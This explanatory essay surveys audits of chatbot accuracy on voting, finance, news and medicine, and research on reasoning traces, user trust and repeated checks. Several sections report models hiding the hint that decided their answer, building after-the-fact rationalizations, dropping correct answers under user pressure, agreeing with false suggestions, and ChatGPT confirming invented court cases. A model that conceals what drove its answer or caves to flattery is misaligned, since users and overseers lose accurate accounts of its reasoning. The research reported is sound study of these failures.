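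The calculation also starts from ordinary conversations and applies improvements measured on difficult ones. OpenAI's August tests used three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the resulting rates don't reflect how common errors are in everyday use.

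A model that improves on one kind of prompt may not improve on another. Luna reduced factual error rates by over 60% on the high-stakes set but by only about 30% on the other two. Sol reduced them by roughly 60% on all three, which makes it more likely that Sol also improved on everyday questions.

Testing on flagged conversations can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a random 10% of questions. If a company gives the new model only the questions that the old one failed, the new model will fail on about 10% of them. That looks like a 90% reduction in errors, although neither model is better than the other. OpenAI's test is probably less distorted than this, since the flagged conversations came from its prior models in general and it presumably ran GPT-5.5 Instant on them afresh.

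Shorter answers can also reduce the response-level error rate, because they contain fewer claims. OpenAI designed the August version of Sol to leave out unnecessary detail, and its average reply on HealthBench, a test of health questions, was 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If its replies also made about a fifth fewer claims, that would explain only a small part of the 68% reduction, so most of the improvement is probably real.

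Everyday errors are therefore very likely less common than in 2025, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate by how much. These comparisons stop at GPT-5.6, which most paying users no longer get by default. Even a low error rate would affect many people. About a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI. If each received one answer a week and 1% of answers contained a major error, ten million people would receive a wrong answer each week.

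### Voting rules

Ordinary conversations include many questions that a chatbot is very unlikely to get wrong. Outside auditors usually pick one subject where mistakes matter, and several picked voting before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Even a question about how to register requires the chatbot to find the rules for the right state and year, then check for exceptions.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the consultancy Dewey Square Group ask seven chatbots real voter questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's report of the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers had mistakes serious enough that someone might miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day.

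The error rate depends heavily on which questions are counted. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, gives the same study's rate as 5.1% across all voter questions.

The error rate also depends on the chatbot. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT, so the 13.9% average isn't a good estimate for any of the three. If these rates cover the logistics questions and every chatbot answered the same number of them, the other four chatbots averaged about 7%. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

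An earlier audit describes its methods in more detail. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research organization (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 that contained a false or misleading claim. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. Seven analysts marked the answers to the ordinary questions against a reference the team compiled from official sources.

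In English, 29% of the ordinary answers had a problem. About 6% were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, and DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on information from past elections in 20% of its English answers.

De la Fuente and colleagues say the inaccurate and outdated answers, 12% of the total, are the ones that could seriously mislead voters. But their marking guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a voter having a ballot rejected, missing a deadline or being turned away. By that definition, some of the 16% of answers marked incomplete could be as harmful as false ones, so 12% is too low an estimate of the answers that could seriously mislead voters.

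GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered only 150 ordinary questions in English, so the five-point gap between the top two could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the other four is too large to be explained that way.

All six models did worse in Spanish, with 55% of answers accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. GPT-5.5 fell the least, to 82%. Someone who asks in Spanish may therefore get a much less reliable answer than the headline rate suggests, even from the same model.

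The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so these rates are probably higher than a national sample would give. Even so, their 12% is close to IFPG's 13.9%, and ChatGPT did comparatively well in both audits while Claude did poorly. This is fairly good evidence that popular chatbots gave outdated or false answers to about one in eight questions about voting rules, and that the rate differed greatly between products.

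### How a financial test reached 57%

In September 2026, Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, published a much worse result. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn gave 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, and ran each question five times. After excluding one retired model, Saturn found that the models failed 57% of the time.

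An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. The chances of getting each item right therefore multiply, as they do for the steps in a long chain of reasoning. If an answer needs eight items and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will include all eight only 43% of the time, which happens to be the average pass rate in Saturn's test. Saturn's questions may need more or fewer items, but the example shows how a mostly correct answer can fail.

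The breakdown of errors supports this interpretation. The table shows approximate shares of all answers, calculated from Saturn's shares of failed answers and assuming each failure has only one type. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
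| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Used out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1% |
| Other failures | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half of the failures were omissions, so the headline that chatbots give "wrong" answers most of the time is misleading. An omission can still be harmful, though. If a chatbot tells the homeowner when refinancing would break even but leaves out a penalty for repaying the old loan early, its advice may be bad even if everything it wrote is true.

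Pass rates were also much lower on harder questions. The average was 54% on general questions that needed no calculation and 12% on questions with several parts, interacting tax rules and precise figures. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning had the best overall pass rate, at 61%, but it failed 67% of the hard questions. Because these questions most need multi-step reasoning, a model's average score can overstate how reliable its multi-step answers are.

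In this test, paid models failed 49% of the time and free models 63%. The best free model, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed 56% of the time, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82%.

Saturn's customers sell professional advice, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that consumers need it. That doesn't make the results false, but choosing the required items takes judgment, and a stricter list produces a higher error rate. All of the more than 10,000 responses answer the same 121 questions, so the sample is smaller than the total suggests, and a different set of questions could have moved the rate by several points.

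The British consumer organization Which? tested chatbots on money and other consumer matters and gave them higher scores. Accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The two organizations marked answers differently, so the scores don't show whether chatbots improved or got worse between the tests. In the Which? test, ChatGPT made up a savings product and recommended a pensions service that no longer exists, while Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

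### News and false claims

In the best-known audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing affected 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. These results come from models that are now old.

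Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran a newer test with more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or sources, which are harder to judge than facts.

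The 36% is still far above the roughly one in eight from the voting audits. Forum AI asked about news as well as procedures, and a long answer about a campaign contains many claims, any of which could be wrong. The news questions also concern recent events, so a model has to look up the answers rather than rely on its training.

Good sources didn't prevent mistakes. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude had the highest average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 25% for Gemini and 43% for Grok. Many errors in answers about finance and markets were small, such as a stock price off by a few dollars or a date off by one day. Others were large; Gemini put the 2026 rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. De la Fuente and colleagues also found no clear relationship between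 the kinds of sources a model cited and the accuracy of its answers.

Some audits test chatbots on claims known to be false. The news-rating company NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). With only ten claims, one that every chatbot repeated would add ten percentage points to the rate.

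Chatbots did much better on false claims in the voting audit. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions in English about election controversies, no model affirmed the false claim more than 4% of the time, although Muse Spark and Gemini gave hedged or unclear answers to about one in five. A chatbot can find many fact-checks on long-running controversies such as voting machine security, but there may be none on a rumor that started yesterday.

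Publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from repeating misinformation. In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation before and after Full Fact had written about it.

### The same question every day

Most of these audits ask each question once or a few times in a short period, so they can't show whether a user would get the same answer next week. Full Fact designed its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), to test this. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact marked the answers by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility,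 which includes balance on political questions.

The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different rules. The American voting audits found the same kinds of error with states and election years, and Which? found them with tax rates. Chatbots seem especially likely to make mistakes about rules that vary by place or change over time, such as loan fees.

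Daily repetition makes the test good at detecting inconsistency. If a chatbot answers a question correctly six days out of seven, a single test would probably record it as correct, but one user in seven would get a wrong answer. Repetition doesn't widen the range of subjects, however. Each chatbot gives 1,540 answers over ten weeks, all to the same 22 questions, so the benchmark can't provide a general error rate.

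### Which version did the auditors test?

The audits covered different products and plans, and most of them leave the reasoning effort unclear.

| Audit | Products and plans | How testers reached them | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, IFPG (October 2026) | Seven products, plans unclear | Partly through an API | Unclear |
| Voting, de la Fuente and colleagues (June 2026) | Default free models from six companies | API for five, Meta's chatbot by hand | Unclear |
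| Finance, Saturn (September 2026) | Free and paid models | Unclear | Varied by model |
| News, EBU and BBC (2025) | Free versions of four assistants | Consumer products | Unclear |
| News, Forum AI (May 2026) | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, plans unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Daily questions, Full Fact (October 2026) | Several leading chatbots, plans unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

An API lets other software send messages directly to a model. It is convenient for auditors because a program can submit thousands of questions, but it may leave out the system prompt and safeguards that a company adds to its own app. Anthropic objected to IFPG's study for this reason, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. Google objected similarly to Full Fact's August analysis,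 arguing that most people don't use AI through an API.

The objection is reasonable, and de la Fuente and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation of their work. But the objection doesn't show that the apps are more accurate. Anthropic and Google could answer it better by publishing error rates for the products that people use.

OpenAI objected to a separate part of NPR's report, in which journalists pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races and four eventually produced lists. OpenAI said this was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". That may well be true, but it doesn't affect the 13.9% error rate for voting logistics.

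The uncertainty about reasoning effort is harder to resolve because companies have said less about it. Most ChatGPT use is at the lowest settings, so an audit at high effort could make the product look better than it is for most people. Saturn labels its Luna result "max", which isn't an option in ChatGPT's menu. If that label refers to reasoning effort, free users who ask financial questions without pressing Think might see a failure rate above 56%. Saturn's comparison of free and paid models also can't show how much reasoning helps, because paying users often get a different model as well as more reasoning effort.

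Companies can also change their chatbots without releasing a new model. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions. Neither company gave an error rate from before or after its change.

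## Can users tell when a reasoned answer is wrong?

Reading a chatbot's reasoning may not help users catch an error before they act on it. In one experiment, people accepted 54% of a reasoning model's wrong answers whether they saw its full reasoning trace or only its answer. Challenging the chatbot isn't a reliable way to check an answer either, because many models abandon right answers when a user disagrees.

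### What appears on the screen

Chat products differ in how much of the reasoning they show. The table uses a version of the refinancing question in which the model divides 4,800 by 160 and gets 20 instead of 30.

| Display | What the homeowner might see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | "4,800 ÷ 160 = 20" | Every number and step that the model wrote down |
| Summary | "Compared the fees with the monthly savings" | Whether the model considered the right things, and any numbers the summary includes |
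| Progress line | "Looking up loan fees" | What kind of work the product reports doing |
| Nothing | Only the answer | The answer itself |

According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning. A summary can help a reader check an answer, but it can't establish what happened in the steps it omits, as Yu and colleagues point out. If a second model writes the summary, it can add its own mistakes. A homeowner who sees the wrong fee in a summary can't tell whether the first model used that fee or the second model miscopied the correct one.

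In research that Yu and colleagues review, training that penalized long traces removed clues that a monitor could have used, with little loss of accuracy. A short trace may therefore contain fewer signs of trouble than a long one without being more reliable.

### Traces that leave out the reason

Even a full trace may omit what determined the answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

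In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

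The kind of hint also mattered. The table leaves out the sixth kind, which only changed the order of the options and rarely affected the answer.

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 70% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78% |
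| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79% |

The first two hints resemble things people often say to chatbots. A homeowner might write "last week you told me to refinance" or "my brother-in-law is a broker and he says to take it". These hints were also the least likely to be acknowledged in the traces, so the homeowner could get a page of arithmetic in favor of refinancing and no sign that the brother-in-law's opinion had decided the answer.

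Users who see only the final answer would know even less. Young searched the traces and answers for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 88% of traces but only 29% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, respectively. Keyword searching is crude, but a gap this large suggests that users who can't see the trace often miss the most useful warning.

The exact rates are much less certain. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young thinks that his more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference. The rates also depend on the grader. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces, Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with 68%, but a combination of keyword rules and other models put it first with 99%. Some models may also have switched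 answers by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

### The same problem without hints

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes, and asked 15 models each question ten times.

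In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was farther south, it correctly answered no because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was farther south, it often answered no again, on the grounds that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents. In a larger sample of 200 replies to each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%. Each argument might convince a reader who saw it alone, and the problem is obvious only to someone who asks both questions.

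Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did much worse on one version than on the other and the difference matched its general lean toward yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 1.84% without thinking and 0.04% with a small thinking budget. A larger budget raised Claude's rate slightly, because on some questions the model invented reasons for a definite answer instead of declining to answer.

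Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did very badly in Anthropic's test and almost perfectly in this one. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's percentage covers only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin's covers all pairs, including the many that the model got right. Arcuschin's test also detects unfaithfulness only when a model's two answers are inconsistent, so a model that made the same unexplained assumption in both could pass.

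Some of the contradictions may also arise because changing the order of the names changes which facts the model recalls. The reasoning it gives could then be the real basis for each answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain all the contradictions, partly because signs of the bias were already present inside the model before it began to reason.

### Finding errors without knowing the cause

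A trace can help readers check an answer even if it doesn't explain how the model reached it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, and readers can draw different conclusions in each.

In the first case, a model rationalizes an answer it reached for another reason, such as a hint. One model received a trigonometry problem with a suggestion that the answer was 4. Researchers examined its internal computation and found that it had worked backward to produce steps ending in 4. Barez and colleagues consider this kind of trace actively misleading.

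In the second, the model writes down a mistake and then silently corrects it. It might calculate one side of a triangle as 16 and then use the right value, 13, in the next line. The answer is correct, but the written steps don't lead to it. A careful reader can notice the inconsistency without access to the model.

In the third case, the model uses a shortcut that its trace leaves out. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku partly used something like a memorized table of approximate sums, but when asked for its method, it described the school method of carrying the one. That method is valid, so a reader could still use it to check the result.

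The homeowner can check the statements in the trace, but can't be sure from it why the model gave its advice. If the trace contains "4,800 ÷ 160 = 20", that statement is wrong whether or not the model relied on it. But even if every line is correct, the model might have given different advice without the remark about the brother-in-law. The homeowner could test this by asking again in a new chat and leaving out the remark.

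Researchers often miss this distinction too. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about step-by-step reasoning, and about 22% relied on traces as an account of what the model was doing internally. The estimate is rough because it depends on GPT-4o's reading of excerpts.

### Do visible steps make people too trusting?

Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps people judge answers they can't work out themselves. They showed 125 high school graduates eight difficult problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each of five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers.

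| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people who saw it judged somewhat better overall. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by only four points. These figures don't support very well their conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct.

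Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. The apparent benefit of seeing arguments on both sides is one of these small differences. The researchers' recommendation to show users both sides is sensible, but it needs a larger trial.

More worryingly, none of this material helped much. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its users judge answers as the full-trace group did. Out of 1,000 answers, they accept 675 of the 900 right ones and 54 of the 100 wrong ones. About 7.4% of the answers they accept are wrong, compared with 10% if they had accepted everything, but they also reject 225 right answers. Real users would probably be less suspicious of a chatbot they knew to be usually right, and so would reject fewer answers, both right and wrong.

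Participants were also poor judges of which explanations showed how the model worked. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the actual trace. But a different model, which had no part in solving the problem, had written the argument afterward. People seem to prefer a fluent explanation to a messy trace.

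Finding a reasoning trace unhelpful may be a weak sign that the answer is wrong. Based on the published figures, about 56% of answers were wrong when participants found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful.

Larger experiments give more reason to worry about explanations in general. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate. Neither study tested the raw traces of reasoning models, so their results apply more directly to the explanations in a chatbot's replies.

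### The flaws that readers miss

Some errors are much easier to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about pictures. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 16% |
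| Missing step or premise | 39% |
| Contradiction | 69% |
| Invented detail | 66% |

The 39% for missing steps overstates how many readers noticed the omission, since 16% reported an error where there was none. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the unedited explanations that Park and colleagues collected from six models, and they made up more than half of the failures in Saturn's test of financial advice. A common and costly type of error may therefore also be the hardest to notice. A homeowner who doesn't know that early-repayment penalties exist can't tell from rereading an answer that it has left one out.

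The tone of the explanation also affected whether readers reported errors. Words like "definitely" and "clearly" lowered the odds that a reader would report one by almost 40%, enough to reduce an even chance to about 38%. Readers' agreement with the verdict and their stated trust in the system hardly changed, so they didn't seem to notice the effect of the tone.

People who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report errors, although the correlation was fairly weak. Moral judgments may exaggerate this tendency because readers already have opinions about them. But the researchers asked participants whether there was an error, which a chatbot doesn't do. Someone skimming an answer on a phone would probably notice fewer flaws.

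### Asking "are you sure?"

A user who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot whether it is sure. This is not a reliable test, because models often keep a wrong answer or change a right one.

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to false suggestions. For each of 1,000 popular films, a model wrote two true statements and two false ones, then judged in a separate step whether each was true. When GPT-5 gave a definite answer, its judgments matched its original labels 99% of the time, so it could usually recognize its own falsehoods.

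The researchers then had a simulated user describe the two false scenes as personal favorites. DeepSeek's reasoning model went along with 65% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 59%, compared with 13% for GPT-5 and 11% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 very rarely did. Training in reasoning evidently didn't protect DeepSeek's model, which called one nonexistent scene from *The Shawshank Redemption* "gut-wrenching".

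GPT-5 looked much worse after a small change in the conversation. When the user asked "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?", it said there was one for 46% of films, and for 68% after the user insisted. The researchers estimate that only about 12% of the films contain such a reference. A model that resists false suggestions may also resist true ones. Claude Opus 4 said there was a reference for 9% of films even after the user insisted, so it must have missed some real ones.

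The researchers accessed these 2025 models through APIs, and RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* cautions that the chat products may behave differently. The word "lie" in the headline also overstates the evidence, since the study didn't test whether the models aimed to mislead anyone.

A newer test, from a November 2026 report on climate information by UNESCO and University College London, comes closer to asking "are you sure?". According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information, report finds* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users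 disagreed.

About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This figure excludes answers that never changed, so it is not the share of all answers that models reverse when challenged, though the report's lead author came close to describing it that way in an interview. It suggests that mild doubt is often enough to change an answer, and that a user doesn't need to invent evidence to get a wrong one.

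To see how this affects the "are you sure?" test, suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. When the user objects, it abandons a third of its right answers, roughly in line with the climate report, and 60% of its wrong ones.

| Original answer | Changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right (900) | 300 | 600 |
| Wrong (100) | 60 | 40 |

The chatbot changes 360 answers, of which 300, or 83%, were originally right. Even if the other 60 all became right, a user who always accepted the new answer would end up with 660 right answers instead of 900. The answers the chatbot keeps when challenged are right 94% of the time, only slightly above the original 90%.

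A neutral "are you sure?" is milder than disagreement, so it might lead a model to abandon fewer right answers. But right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, so even a modest tendency to give in will turn many right answers into wrong ones. The model may also justify its new answer without admitting that the user's doubt caused the change, as models in Young's test often did after a hint from a professor. A reversal is worth taking seriously if it comes with a reason the user can check, such as a specific mistake in the division.

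### When patients ask the questions

A University of Oxford trial shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

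When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and chose the right level of care about 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 45%. They did no better than the fourth group.

Part of the problem was that many people left out important symptoms, and the chatbots often answered without asking about them. In one scenario about bleeding around the brain, two participants described similar symptoms in slightly different words. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

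Many participants also failed to pick out the right suggestion from the chatbot's reply, where it usually appeared alongside wrong ones. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations or more, but participants included one in their final answers far less often. Missing a right suggestion and accepting a wrong one both come from difficulty in judging which parts of a reply to believe.

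The models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Newer chatbots may ask better follow-up questions and offer fewer wrong suggestions, which could close much of the gap. Higher scores on medical tests wouldn't show that the gap had closed, because the 2024 models also did well when given the full scenario. The researchers also tried simulated patients in place of the human participants, and the simulated patients did considerably better.

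The same gap probably affects the error rates in the audits of voting and financial advice, because the auditors chose what information to put in each question and experts marked the replies. A homeowner who forgets to mention the planned move could get worse advice from the same model than an auditor would.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers are trained and professionally obliged to check what they submit, yet many have filed documents with invented citations. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a document citing several nonexistent decisions. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. When he asked whether the others were fake, the reply was that they were real and could be found in legal databases. In June 2023, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

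ChatGPT should have changed its answer here but didn't. Asking "are you sure?" can therefore lead a chatbot to change a right answer or confirm a wrong one.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025, it had passed 700 cases and he was adding several a day. Many involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case, but hundreds involve lawyers.

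The database can't show how often legal answers are wrong, because nobody knows how many filings involved a chatbot. It also includes only errors that someone noticed and a court addressed in a decision. Citations to real cases that don't support the argument are harder to catch than invented ones, so they are probably more common in court than the database suggests.

The lawyers in these cases could usually have found the problem in a few minutes, so their mistake was mostly a failure to look. Palod's participants, in contrast, struggled with physics problems they couldn't solve. A clearer reasoning trace might have helped those participants, but it would have done little for a lawyer who never searched for the case.

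## Which checks make multi-step answers more reliable?

A useful check on a chatbot's answer has to add something new, because rereading the answer often doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. Asking the same model again adds very little, because each attempt comes from the same training and usually the same information. Comparing an answer about a loan with the lender's own quote, or using a program to do the division, adds much more, but the most independent checks work on the fewest questions.

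### Asking several times

One of the simplest checks is majority voting, in which a person or a program asks the same question several times in separate conversations and takes the most common answer. If each attempt is right with probability p and the attempts are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent attempts each have an 80% chance of being right, there is a 51.2% chance that all three are right and a 38.4% chance that exactly two are. The chance that at least two are right is therefore about 90%.

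| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

On a yes-or-no question, majority voting across several attempts makes the answer less reliable if the model is usually wrong. When there are many possible answers, voting can still help because the wrong attempts may give different answers, leaving the correct one as the most common. Three attempts also use three times as much computing as one.

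The bigger problem with voting is that a model's errors usually aren't independent. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right every time and the other 20% wrong every time. A majority vote over several attempts is then right 80% of the time, the same as a single attempt. If only half of the errors repeat on every attempt and the rest are independent, a vote over three attempts raises accuracy to about 87%.

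In *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, Litwin and Parente (2026) found close to the worst case for majority voting. They gave Claude 20 multiple-choice medical cases repeatedly. It was right every time on nine cases, wrong every time on ten, and right 90% of the time on the last, so a majority vote would have raised its accuracy only from 49.5% to 50%. The sample is small and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model without reasoning training, but GPT-5's failures on METR's tasks also clustered.

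Agreement between a model's answers is hard to interpret because the attempts may share errors. If a model is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, three matching answers are right 98% of the time when its errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they are completely shared. The user can't tell whether the errors are shared. Yu and colleagues call agreement weak evidence when the attempts share a false premise. For example, three answers to a refinancing question could easily agree because all three used the same outdated web page.

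### Four right answers out of four

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* defines a measure called "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as solved only if the model gets it right in all four attempts. For programming contests, OpenAI used the worst of four solutions.

OpenAI introduced the measure in December 2024 to promote o1 pro mode, a slower version of o1 that used more computing power and came with a $200 monthly plan. *Higher Reasoning* points out that pro mode was only slightly better than o1 on single attempts, but more clearly better over four. On competition mathematics, pro mode had a 4/4 score of 80% and o1 had 67%, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI releases 200 ChatGPT Pro*.

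Beecom's *Openai Introduces Chatgpt Pro With O1 Pro Mode At 200 Month* reports that pro mode scored 86% on single attempts. If its errors were independent, it would get all four attempts right on only 55% of problems (0.86⁴). It actually did so on 80%, which means that most failures fell on the same few problems. If both scores come from the same attempts, pro mode was right only about 30% of the time on the remaining fifth of the problems, so voting would probably have corrected few of those answers.

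The measure suits people who depend on a chatbot every day, because an average can hide a model that is right one day and wrong the next. OpenAI used it again for o3-pro in June 2025. But it requires a list of correct answers. A homeowner who gets the same advice four times learns only that the model is consistent, and Claude was also consistent on the ten cases it always got wrong.

### Review by the same model or another one

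In self-review, the model reads its own answer and looks for mistakes. This takes less computation than several new attempts, but it is less independent because the model starts from the faulty answer. Sinha and colleagues found little lasting benefit in telling models to recalculate, and a user's doubt can make a model abandon a right answer. Yu and colleagues add that a self-check can repeat the false premise it was supposed to catch, such as an invented loan fee.

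A second model may catch more errors, but it can also flag correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the second model flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 170 answers, 90 of which are right. Of the 830 answers that pass, 20 are wrong, or 2.4%.

Yu and colleagues recommend reporting both coverage, the share of questions a system like this answers (here 83%), and selective risk, the error rate among those answers (here 2.4%). A reviewer that rejects nearly everything could have a very low selective risk and still be useless. In *HALLMARK*, one of the tests they discuss, false alarms were a serious problem even for checkers that caught most errors.

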